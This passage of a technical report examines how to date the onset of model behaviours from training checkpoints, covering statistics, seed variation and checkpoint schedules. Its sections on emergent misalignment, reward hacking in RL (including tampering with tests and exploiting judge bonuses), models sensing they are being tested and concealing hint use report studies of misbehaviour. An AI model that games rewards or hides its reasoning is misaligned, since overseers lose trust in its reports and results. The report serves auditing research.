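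Many of these methods also require a minimum number of checkpoints on each side of a change. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied one called PELT, with a minimum of three on each side, to 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-weight Pythia model and dated a change in the model's internal activity to step 256. Because the last three checkpoints were at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000, this setup could not have dated any change after step 32,000, in the last 78% of the run.

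A preset threshold is the safest of the three approaches for an audit because an outsider can repeat it exactly and its result is already a bracket. Change-point detection is more useful for finding stretches of training to examine more closely.

### Rare behaviors

A score of zero on a short test is weak evidence that a behavior is absent. The standard error formula gives zero in this case, which would wrongly suggest certainty. If a behavior occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

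(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a behavior never occurs in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. With the 60 trials per model in Anthropic's test for biased reasoning, that upper limit would be about 5%, or higher if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

Sampling too few responses can make a behavior seem to start much later than it did. Suppose a behavior starts abruptly and from then on occurs in 1 of every 1,000 responses. An auditor who samples 100 responses per checkpoint has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at each one, and on average will miss it at the first nine or ten. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the average delay would be about 9,500 steps. Sampling 3,000 responses per checkpoint raises the chance to 95%.

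The earlier end of the bracket has the same problem, because zero occurrences in 100 trials don't show that a checkpoint lacks a behavior this rare. The auditor could pool results from five neighboring checkpoints with 600 trials each, but that would measure their average rate and make a change within the group hard to date.

If a single token is enough to identify the behavior, the auditor can read that token's probability directly from the model instead of sampling. Baherwani and colleagues could track the correct token's probability this way while it was still very small. But cheating on a long task usually involves many tokens and can take many forms, so the auditor has to run the task repeatedly.

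### False onsets from repeated testing

An auditor who tests enough checkpoints will eventually see a pass by luck. Suppose a model never acquires a behavior, but each checkpoint has an independent 5% chance of passing the test anyway. The chance of at least one false pass is 64% after 20 checkpoints and more than 99.9% after all 154 Pythia checkpoints. An auditor who stops at the first pass will record a false onset at about the twentieth checkpoint on average.

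Searching by halving takes only about eight tests, but a single wrong result can send the search into the wrong half of the run. If each test has a 5% chance of error, all eight are right only 66% of the time.

Trying many behaviors, thresholds or parts of the model makes false passes more likely. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of words such as "lamb". They compared each head's attention with the model's performance over training. The 410-million-weight model has 384 heads, so at a 5% false-positive rate, about 19 unrelated heads would seem to matter by chance. Rivière and Trott corrected for this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported.

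Automatic alarms have the same weakness. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three change-point methods on non-language models whose declines the researchers could date independently. Even the best combinations of method and signal, chosen after the fact, caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten passes through the training data. They also raised alarms in some runs with no decline.

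An auditor can reduce false onsets by setting a higher threshold. Keeping the total risk of a false onset at 5% across 154 checkpoints would require a score about 3.4 standard errors above its starting level, compared with 1.6 for a single test. The higher threshold makes real onsets harder to detect, so the bracket gets wider unless the test gets longer.

Requiring three passes in a row also works well if lucky passes are independent, keeping the total risk below 2%. But reusing the same questions makes lucky passes more likely to cluster, and the rule rejects real episodes that appear at only one or two checkpoints. It is safer to scan with one set of questions and then retest the checkpoints around the apparent onset with a new set.

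### Variation between training runs

Training the same model again with a different seed can change when a behavior appears, or whether it appears at all. EleutherAI used the PolyPythias, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, to compare the timing of training phases. A statistical model assigned each checkpoint to one of five phases, using summary figures about the weights. The table gives the average step of each phase change for three of the sizes, with the standard deviation across seeds:

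| Size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The figure of ±0 means that all ten 160M runs first changed phase at the same checkpoint, but their true dates could still differ by up to 1,000 steps. The 410M figures vary far more, even though they leave out two runs in which the prediction error spiked and performance dropped sharply. These phases describe the weights, so the dates of behavioral transitions may vary by more or less than this.

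Some behaviors have fairly consistent dates. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds at each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the standard deviation of the induction onset was between about 2% and 16%. Timing varied more in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which studied a transition in a controlled task. In settings where all three seeds made the transition within 50,000 steps, the standard deviation ranged from 22% to 71% of the average time, with a median of 31%.

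Other runs never make the transition. Baherwani and colleagues found that some seeds of the smaller Pythia models never learned their repetition task, while other seeds of the same size did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance across seeds can split into two clusters, runs that succeed and runs that fail. An average onset across such runs would not describe the ones that failed.

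This variation limits how well one run's date predicts another's. Suppose a behavior appears at step 20,000 in one run, and its timing has a standard deviation of 31% across runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 8,800 steps, so the behavior could plausibly appear anywhere from step 3,000 to step 37,000 in a second run. An auditor who dated the behavior in an open model, or in a developer's retrained copy, could not assume the same date for the original model.

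Variation between seeds doesn't affect the date within the original run, because its checkpoints record what happened with that seed. Evidence from inside the run can also improve a forecast. In 80 runs of small transformers, Howe found that a behavior appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which an internal precursor appeared. If the precursor appeared at step 10,000, the forecast for the behavior would be about step 11,900, even if the average for other seeds were different. This method requires a known precursor, and Howe doesn't claim that the ratio holds for the largest models.

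## How fast do behaviors change in the later stages of training?

Researchers have timed several unwanted behaviors in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most arose within a few hundred steps. Some complete fine-tuning runs last only about 40 steps. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as is common in pretraining, would usually have checkpoints only from before and after the change.

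After the main part of pretraining, a model may go through midtraining and then up to three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last.

The amount of data per step varies widely in these stages. One SFT step of Olmo 3 7B covers about a million tokens, while a step in a small fine-tuning experiment may cover 128 short examples.

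### Published checkpoints from fine-tuning and RL

Ai2 saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B Instruct every 20 steps during RL and released them to support research on that stage. The interval for OLMo 2 7B Instruct appears to be 60 steps, but this is unconfirmed.

The interval is harder to find for the newer Olmo 3 models. Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Think* gives the label format for post-training checkpoints, `step_XXXX`, and code for listing them, but not the interval between them. Its example label is step 1,375, so the RL stage presumably lasted at least that many steps.

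Checkpoint coverage also varies within the family. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a "checkpointing issue" left only the final few RL checkpoints of that model for release. The model's score on AIME 2025, a math competition, rose from 23.3 before RL to 57.9 after it, but the released checkpoints don't show when most of that gain came. An auditor who needs particular checkpoints should confirm during the run that the files exist and load.

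Other groups have rerun Olmo 3's fine-tuning and saved their own checkpoints:

| Run | Length | Checkpoints | Gaps in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT rerun | 42,856 steps | 20, from step 500 | 500 to 4,856 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SFT rerun | 3,252 steps | 4, from step 1,000 | 1,000, then 252 at the end |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, start of SFT | first 100 steps | steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 25 |

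OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* describes the longest of these runs. OpenEuroLLM, a European open-model project, saved checkpoints more often early in the run because it expected the biggest changes there. The checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart up to step 5,000 and mostly 2,000 to 4,000 steps apart after that. A thousand steps cover about 1.1 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as in Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage.

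This run makes two passes through its data, and the second begins at about step 21,400. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 21,000 and 24,000. If a behavior first appears in the step-24,000 checkpoint, the repeated data may have caused it, but it could also have emerged during the last 400 or so steps of the first pass.

The much shorter Instruct run has the 1,000-step spacing common in pretraining. OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints* lists steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,252, so each full gap is 31% of the stage. The run starts from the finished Think SFT model, which an auditor has to use as the "before" checkpoint because using the pretrained base model would add 42,856 steps to the bracket.

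cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* has the closest spacing of the three. The team repeated the first 100 steps of Ai2's recipe, with the same data order, to trace when the model begins to say that it might be in a test. It has published the checkpoints but apparently no measurements from them, so it remains unknown whether this behavior changes during those 100 steps. If it does, the files could date the change to within 25 steps.

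### Behaviors dated only to a stage

Many published comparisons use one checkpoint from the end of each stage. The scores that LLM360 reports for K2-V2 include some very large changes between stages:

| Test | End of pretraining | Midtraining 1 | Midtraining 2 | Midtraining 3 | Midtraining 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.8 | 38.2 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
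| Countdown (number puzzles) | 1.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 |

The MATH score more than doubled during the third midtraining stage, while the HumanEval score barely changed. These scores place the rise in MATH within that stage, but they don't show whether it took most of the stage or a small part of it.

They also don't show that the model learned that much more mathematics, because a model that starts writing out its reasoning can solve more problems with knowledge it already had. LLM360's technical report says it used midtraining to introduce planning and backtracking, longer contexts and more synthetic text.

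Checkpoints from inside the stage would help separate these explanations. If the score jumped soon after the stage began, a change in how the model answers would be the more likely cause. A steady climb would fit gradual learning better, but the model could have adopted the new style on a few more kinds of problem at a time. Auditors could check this by reading the answers at each checkpoint. Nine evenly spaced checkpoints would narrow the bracket to a tenth of the stage.

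LLM360 has released intermediate checkpoints from every midtraining stage, and its technical report describes curves that follow the model's abilities through the stages. It may therefore be possible to date changes more closely without new training. This would be especially useful for Countdown, where the score fell by 17 points in the third stage and rose by 40 in the fourth. The score may have fallen steadily through the third stage, or fallen quickly and begun to recover before the stage ended.

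Olmo 3 7B Think shows a similar but smaller jump. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Ai2 reports scores of 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after RL. The gain came during RL, and the `step_XXXX` checkpoints could date it more closely.

The dates for behaviors that concern auditors more directly are often just as coarse. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* compares four Olmo 3 checkpoints, one each from pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL, to see whether the model follows hints and conceals this in its written reasoning. It reports that the effects of post-training don't all go in one direction.

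For closed models, outsiders may have only an informed opinion about which stage of training produced a behavior. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception in AI models, discusses signs that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell when it is being tested. His understanding is that these signs came mostly from alignment fine-tuning.

The choice of measure can matter more than the checkpoint spacing when studying a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares two automated judges across four stages of Olmo 3 7B and 32B. One judge scores responses from 0 to 100, and the other uses a coarser scale. They agreed on 86% to 91% of responses from the pretrained models, but on only 37% to 47% after SFT, DPO or RL.

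Much of the judges' early agreement came from both giving zeros. After SFT, the 100-point judge gave scores of 75 or more to 56% to 66% of the responses that the coarser judge scored as zero. Even with checkpoints saved every 25 steps, an auditor using the 100-point judge could therefore report a sharp onset during SFT where an auditor using the coarser judge would see a much smaller change.

### Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

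Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code expresses a wish to harm people when asked about other things. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), this change took a few dozen steps in several of the runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took about 43 steps. They trained a second version of each model on secure code as a control, and repeated the experiment with two seeds. At each checkpoint, the models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

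They looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its control. Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned by the end:

| Model | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, both seeds | step 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | step 12 for one seed, step 24 for the other |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one seed | step 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, one seed | step 32 |
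| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, one seed | step 36 |

The text gives the save interval as 5 steps, but every step in the table is a multiple of 4, so the interval was probably 4. Either way, these brackets are extremely narrow. Four steps cover 512 examples, which a person could read in full. Reading them probably wouldn't reveal a single example that caused the problem, because all the examples were of the same kind. The date is more useful for estimating how much of this material the model could train on before the problem became measurable.

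In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap from the control stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. Since the analysis ends at step 40, the observed change took at most 32 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base still passed at step 36, so its misalignment became significant only at the end, and the change may have been far from complete. A larger test might also have detected some of these onsets earlier.

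The closely spaced checkpoints also showed that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein could not have told from the starting and final models alone that most of the skill came first. In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the misalignment.

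That order may not hold for other training data. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test, and they did so much earlier relative to learning the task. The researchers suggest this is because the training data and the test both concern harm to people. A checkpoint schedule that works for one dataset could therefore start too late for another.

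### Reward hacking during RL

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. RL reinforces whatever earns reward, so a rare trick can quickly become common.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens by deliberately building in the flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using another language model to judge its answers. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Recording the two scores separately let them see when the model began to increase its bonus at the expense of quality.

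They dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures, the average bonus and how often the feature occurred in high-scoring answers, both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common date as the onset and reported the full range.

On the instruction-following dataset, the results were:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset | Range across thresholds |
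|---|---|---|
| Specific words | step 116 | 115 to 161 |
| A specific format | step 301 | 301 to 443 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 478 to 492 |

Three runs on health questions had onsets at steps 68, 91 and 460, with ranges of 4 to 11 steps. In two other settings, one on each dataset, the model never adopted the trick.

In five of the six runs with an onset, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bonus, which also had the widest range of dates. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so it probably needed more training to exploit that bonus. For a slow change like this, the choice of threshold moves the date by up to 142 steps.

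When a model starts hacking seems to depend on how the hack relates to successful answers. Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and found that hacking started earlier for features that tended to occur in successful answers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same model will start hacking at a similar step in a different RL environment.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found similarly fast changes in models that had first gone through SFT. The models began RL with hacking rates near zero and learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. In two of them, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the hacking rate peaked at 80% to 90%.

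The fine-tuning data had prepared these models to hack. Without that extra SFT, only two of eight models learned to exploit the reward. The share of contaminated examples in the SFT data also affected when hacking began in RL and how common it became. An auditor who dated the onset correctly but examined only the RL steps inside the bracket would miss an important cause from an earlier stage.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide the most detailed record of when hacking takes over. They ran RL 325 times on coding problems with known loopholes, using 33 combinations of model and training settings. The runs averaged about 230 steps, and they recorded the hacking rate at every step. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

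A higher hacking rate at the start did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with the same settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset in five others with identical settings, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. For an onset at step 100, the error would be about 24 steps, more than the gap between OLMo 2 1B Instruct's checkpoints.

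### Dating from RL logs

During RL, the model writes responses at every step, and a developer who keeps them can date some behaviors without saved weights. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million attempts over more than 75,000 steps, or about 257 per step. If those attempts were independent, a hacking rate of 50% measured at one step would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because many attempts answer the same problem.

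An auditor can also apply a new test to old responses. If someone discovers a trick months later, they can search the log for its earliest use and trace how it spread. Wang and colleagues built an automated agent that looks for the onset of hacking in records of each response's step, prompt, text and score.

Logs are much less useful for behaviors that the training tasks don't bring out. A log of coding problems is unlikely to show how the model would respond to a question about harming someone, so the auditor would need the weights to test that. SFT doesn't normally produce a log of the model's responses, because the model learns from existing responses instead of writing its own.

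### Developers' own tests of snapshots

Developers have tested their own models partway through RL, but the results they publish can be too coarse to date a change. Anthropic's assessment of biased reasoning, for example, used only three checkpoints from each RL run. If those checkpoints came at steps 100, 500 and 900 of a 1,000-step run, they would be 400 steps apart. The steepest part of any rise in reward hacking that Wang and colleagues measured could fit within one of those gaps.

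OpenAI could track the goblin habit through training more easily because a single word identifies the behavior. Anthropic discarded three days of RL when it rewound Claude Mythos Preview, but how often it saved checkpoints and how precisely it had dated the onset can't be inferred from this.

### How far a 1,000-step schedule falls short

The next table applies a 1,000-step schedule to the runs in this section. It counts only checkpoints saved before the end, since a developer would keep the starting and final models anyway.

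| Run | Length in steps | Intermediate checkpoints | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | about 40 | 0 | misalignment appears after steps 8 to 36 |
| RL on coding problems | about 230 on average | 0 | onset varies with settings and between runs |
| RL with a biased judge | at least 492 in the longest case | none before any onset | hacking begins at steps 68 to 478 |
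| Olmo 3 7B Think, RL | probably at least 1,375 | at least 1 | IFEval rises from 75.9 to 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SFT rerun | 3,252 | 3 | — |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT rerun | 42,856 | 42 | — |

The schedule is adequate only for the long SFT run, and even there it would miss the details of what happened in the first 1,000 steps. In the shorter runs where researchers measured an onset, the starting model would be the only checkpoint from before the unwanted behavior appeared.

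When a behavior lasts, wider checkpoint spacing makes it harder to measure precisely how long the transition took. Suppose hacking takes 100 steps to go from rare to common. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, as in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an auditor could narrow the transition's length to a 40-step range. With one every 60 steps, the range would be 120 steps, and the auditor might be unable to rule out a sudden jump. With one every 1,000 steps, the auditor could normally conclude only that the transition took at most 1,000 or 2,000 steps, if the run lasted that long.

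The auditor may miss a temporary behavior. One that lasts 100 steps has a 10% chance of being present at a saved checkpoint if checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but a reliable test is certain to detect it if they are 20 steps apart.

To match the spacing researchers have used, a developer would have to save checkpoints about 50 times as often in RL as in pretraining, and 200 to 250 times as often in a 40-step fine-tuning run. But these stages are short. A 1,375-step RL run with a checkpoint every 20 steps would have 68 intermediate checkpoints, fewer than half as many as a Pythia model.

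## Which schedule dates onsets best for a given number of checkpoints?

For a long pretraining run, the safest choice is a mixed schedule, with checkpoints a constant ratio apart early on and evenly spaced later. Pythia uses one, but its early checkpoints are a factor of two apart, which leaves long gaps just before the even spacing begins. With about the same number of checkpoints, EleutherAI could have cut the gaps around the onset of induction to a seventh of their length by making the later gaps 30% longer.

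A fixed schedule can place extra checkpoints around a behavior's onset only if someone can predict when it will occur. Usable predictions are rare, but one exists for induction. For other behaviors, a developer could use a signal measured during training to decide which checkpoints to keep.

### Even, logarithmic and mixed spacing

If a run lasts *N* steps and the developer saves every *D* steps, then

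number of checkpoints = *N*/*D*

and every bracket is *D* steps long. For Pythia's 143,000 steps, a gap of 1,000 takes 143 checkpoints.

With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes at *r* times the step of the one before. Starting from step *t*₀, the *k*th later checkpoint is at step *t*₀ × *r*ᵏ. Setting this equal to *N* and solving for *k* gives

number of checkpoints = ln(*N*/*t*₀) / ln(*r*)

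If each checkpoint's step number is *r* times the previous one, the bracket between steps *s* and *rs* is (*r* − 1) × *s* steps long, which is always about the same percentage of the onset step. With 5% spacing from step 100, Pythia's 143,000-step run would need ln(1,430)/ln(1.05), or about 149 checkpoints. The gaps would be 5 steps at step 100, 50 steps at step 1,000 and about 6,800 steps at the end.

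The two schedules use almost the same number of checkpoints here. Doubling the length of the run adds 143 checkpoints to the even schedule but only 14 to the logarithmic one, because the gaps in the logarithmic schedule keep growing.

A mixed schedule uses whichever gap is shorter. It starts with a constant ratio and switches to even spacing at step *D*/(*r* − 1), where the two gaps are equal:

number of checkpoints = ln(*t*\*/*t*₀) / ln(*r*) + (*N* − *t*\*)/*D*, where *t*\* = *D*/(*r* − 1)

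With 5% spacing and a maximum gap of 1,000 steps, the schedule switches to even spacing at step 20,000. It uses about 109 checkpoints before the switch and 123 after, for a total of about 232. From step 100 onward, every bracket is at most 1,000 steps long and at most 5% of the training before it.

A developer who can't keep 232 checkpoints could use 10% spacing up to step 13,000 and then save every 1,300 steps. That takes 51 + 100 = 151 checkpoints. (The logarithmic and mixed counts leave out the checkpoints at steps 0 and 100.) Pythia's schedule has roughly the same design, with *r* = 2 and *D* = 1,000.

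### Where each schedule does best

The best schedule depends on when behaviors are likely to begin. The table compares average brackets under two assumptions. In one, an onset is equally likely at every step of the run. In the other, it is equally likely in every doubling of the step count, so it is as likely to fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 50,000 and 100,000.

| Schedule | Checkpoints | Gap near step 700 | Gap at the end | Average bracket, every step equally likely | Average bracket, every doubling equally likely |
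|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, every 1,000 steps | 143 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic, 5% | 149 | 35 | 6,800 | 3,500 | 960 |
| Pythia | 154 | 488 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 770 |
| Mixed, 10% then every 1,300 steps | 151 | 70 | 1,300 | 1,240 | 600 |
| Gap grows with the square root of the step | 150 | 130 | 1,900 | 1,270 | 510 |
| Mixed, 5% then every 1,000 steps | 232 | 35 | 1,000 | 930 | 400 |

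The brackets are in steps, and the last column covers onsets from step 100 onward.

Even when each doubling of the training step count is equally likely to contain the onset, logarithmic spacing gives an average bracket barely shorter than that of even spacing, because a few very long brackets late in the run outweigh the many short ones. Logarithmic spacing is the best choice only if the auditor cares about percentage error, so that being off by 50 steps at step 1,000 is as bad as being off by 5,000 at step 100,000. An auditor who has to search the training text inside the bracket cares about its absolute length.

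The square-root schedule comes from the general rule that the average bracket is shortest when the gap between checkpoints is proportional to 1/√*p*, where *p* is the probability per step of an onset in that stretch of training. Adding one checkpoint to a stretch with gaps of *g* steps shortens the average bracket over the whole run by about *p* × *g*². If this figure is higher in one stretch than in another, moving a checkpoint to the higher stretch shortens the average. The average is therefore shortest when *p* × *g*² is the same everywhere, which makes *g* proportional to 1/√*p*.

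If an onset is equally likely at every step, the rule gives even spacing. If an onset is equally likely in every doubling of the step number, *p* is inversely proportional to the step number, so the gap should grow with the square root of the step number. A stretch where onsets are four times as common should have gaps half as long.

By this rule, Pythia should have had more checkpoints between step 512 and the first few thousand steps, since many known transitions fall there. Adding nine checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and nine in each of the next two gaps, would make all three gaps ten times shorter and raise the total only from 154 to 181.

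### Do later transitions take longer?

The average bracket size matters for dating an onset, but to measure a transition's width, the auditor needs several checkpoints inside it. Logarithmic spacing puts the same number of checkpoints inside each transition if widths grow in proportion to the step number, and even spacing does so if widths stay constant.

The measured widths for Pythia are only weak evidence of growth. They increase from at most 488 steps for induction to perhaps 78,000 or more for the link between term frequency and accuracy, but these are very different behaviors, and the link may have begun earlier than the test could detect.

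Samples of a model's writing also suggest that change slows down as training goes on. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small models for a million steps each. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they generally wrote coherent sentences, though 10.8% of completions still repeated a three-word phrase at least three times. That figure fell to 6.0% by step 100,000, and the next 900,000 steps lowered it only to 4.7%.

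Baherwani and colleagues found abrupt jumps between neighboring Pythia checkpoints at scattered points in training, which is the best evidence against steadily growing transition widths. Such a jump at step 50,000 would have taken at most 1,000 steps, or 2% of the training before it, while a 5% schedule has gaps of about 2,500 steps there. Most of these results come from single prompts, so a broader ability might still develop slowly.

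Two studies of early-warning signals found that the delay between a signal and the behavior grows with the time to onset. Both compare runs that learn at different speeds. Howe found that halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, stretched the delay 2.27 times. A slower run may stretch all its transitions, early and late, so these studies don't establish that later transitions in a run are wider than earlier ones.

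Sparse late checkpoints also make the order of late events harder to determine. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of BERT models learning grammar, one model's predictions of short and long word sequences seemed to improve at the same time, but the paper notes that the model's checkpoints were further apart by then.

Researchers who train models to study learning have mostly saved checkpoints more often early in training. Manna and colleagues say they did this because models change rapidly early on and saving every step would take a lot of storage. Chang and colleagues wanted smoother changes between checkpoints than the usual abrupt switch in spacing gives, so they increased the gap steadily from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. Their gap at step *t* is therefore about 100 + 0.025*t*, which gives 222 checkpoints including step 0.

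Their schedule has roughly the opposite shape to Pythia's. Checkpoints are almost evenly spaced for the first few thousand steps and close to logarithmically spaced afterwards, with each later gap about 2.5% of the training so far. The final gap is 25,000 steps, but it covers only 0.8 billion tokens because their batches were so small. That is less than half of a late Pythia gap. A developer who copied their step numbers with batches of 4 million tokens would have a final gap of 100 billion tokens.

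The evidence on transition widths is too mixed to justify either pure schedule. A mixed schedule limits the dating error for both fast late transitions, which fall in gaps of at most *D* steps, and early ones, which fall in short gaps. The step count used for the ratio should also restart with each stage of training. If it continued from the start of pretraining, a 5% gap after step 143,000 would be 7,150 steps, longer than many complete fine-tuning runs.

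### Can a developer predict where to save densely?

For induction heads, a developer can use the formula by Aoyama and colleagues, which needs only the number of sequences per batch (*B*) and tokens per sequence (*C*):

steps = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

The formula predicts an onset at about step 390 for Pythia and step 290 for Amber. Doubling the batch size cuts the predicted number of steps by 23%, and doubling the sequence length cuts it by 35%. Because each step covers twice as much text, the predicted number of tokens rises by 55% and 30%, respectively.

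Aoyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the onset step, batch size and sequence length for 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights. Adding model size to the formula made no significant difference.

The correlation of .986 between predicted and observed onsets overstates the formula's precision. Both onsets are measured in tokens, so both include the known number of tokens per step as a factor, and that number ranged from about 500 to 2 million across the models. A formula that put every model's onset at the same step would probably also show a strong correlation.

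A developer choosing when to save needs to know the error in steps. Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of settings with three seeds each, and their averages allow a direct comparison:

| Sequences per batch × tokens per sequence | Observed onset | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | step 20,300 | step 15,600 | −23% |
| 16 × 256 | step 6,700 | step 6,600 | −2% |
| 16 × 1,024 | step 3,200 | step 2,800 | −13% |
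| 16 × 2,048 | step 2,900 | step 1,800 | −37% |
| 128 × 1,024 | step 970 | step 1,300 | +34% |
| 512 × 1,024 | step 810 | step 780 | −5% |

One of the three seeds in each row was also used to fit the formula, so errors for new models could be larger.

In the last two rows, quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 sequences made the onset only 16% earlier, while the formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues also see little change beyond 128 sequences and suspect that larger batches eventually stop helping. If so, the formula may predict too early an onset for modern models trained with very large batches, including Amber. They also suspect that very long sequences can delay the onset by making the earlier occurrence harder to find.

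The formula also leaves out the learning rate, although Howe's experiments suggest that it matters. Pythia models of different sizes were trained with different learning rates and still acquired induction between the same two checkpoints. But those checkpoints are almost a factor of two apart, so a fairly large effect could go unnoticed. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect the timing.

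Despite these errors, the formula is accurate enough to help decide when to save checkpoints. A developer could save at 5% spacing from half the predicted step to three times that step. The window extends further after the predicted step to allow for the delay between the change in attention and the change in the model's output. For Pythia, it runs from about step 195 to step 1,170, which covers the whole bracket in which induction appeared, and takes ln(6)/ln(1.05), or about 37 checkpoints. Amber would need the same number, from step 145 to step 870.

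Nobody can build a formula like this for an unforeseen behavior. Aoyama and colleagues needed a named behavior, a way to measure it and dozens of models in which it had already appeared. Such a formula is also accurate only if the settings determine the timing fairly closely. It would predict the same onset for all the Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues tested, although their onsets varied widely.

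Predicting when one behavior will emerge may not help much with dating related behaviors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expected persona vectors to emerge early in Olmo 3's training run, so they placed more of their 17 tested checkpoints there. This worked for the evil vector but not for the humor vector, which emerged much later.

### Saving when a live signal changes

A developer who can't predict the timing could save more often when some cheap measurement suggests that the model is changing. The obvious difficulty is that the change may have started before the measurement reacts. A rolling buffer, which keeps only the most recent checkpoints, solves this:

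1. The software saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and deletes the oldest when there are more than 20.
2. It measures the signal at the same interval.
3. If the signal crosses a threshold, the software keeps all 20 checkpoints permanently and goes on saving every 50 steps until the signal settles.

With *m* checkpoints in the buffer, *d* steps apart, the oldest is at least (*m* − 1) × *d* steps old. In this example that is 950 steps, so if the alarm comes up to 950 steps after the onset, the buffer still holds a checkpoint from before the onset. The buffer uses a fixed amount of storage however long the run is.

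Saving is therefore less demanding than forecasting, and a signal that researchers reject as a forecast can be good enough to trigger a save. Howe compared two signals in 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language. The first, the score of the earlier attention head that induction heads build on, crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared. The second, the loss (average prediction error), crossed its threshold a median of 50 steps before induction appeared and, in the worst case, 25 steps after it appeared. Howe concludes that the loss rule detects the change as it happens, which is enough for a developer who keeps a buffer.

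Howe picked the loss rule's threshold knowing the results, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. The artificial language also contained a lot of repetition, so learning to continue repeated sequences probably affected the loss more than it would in ordinary text.

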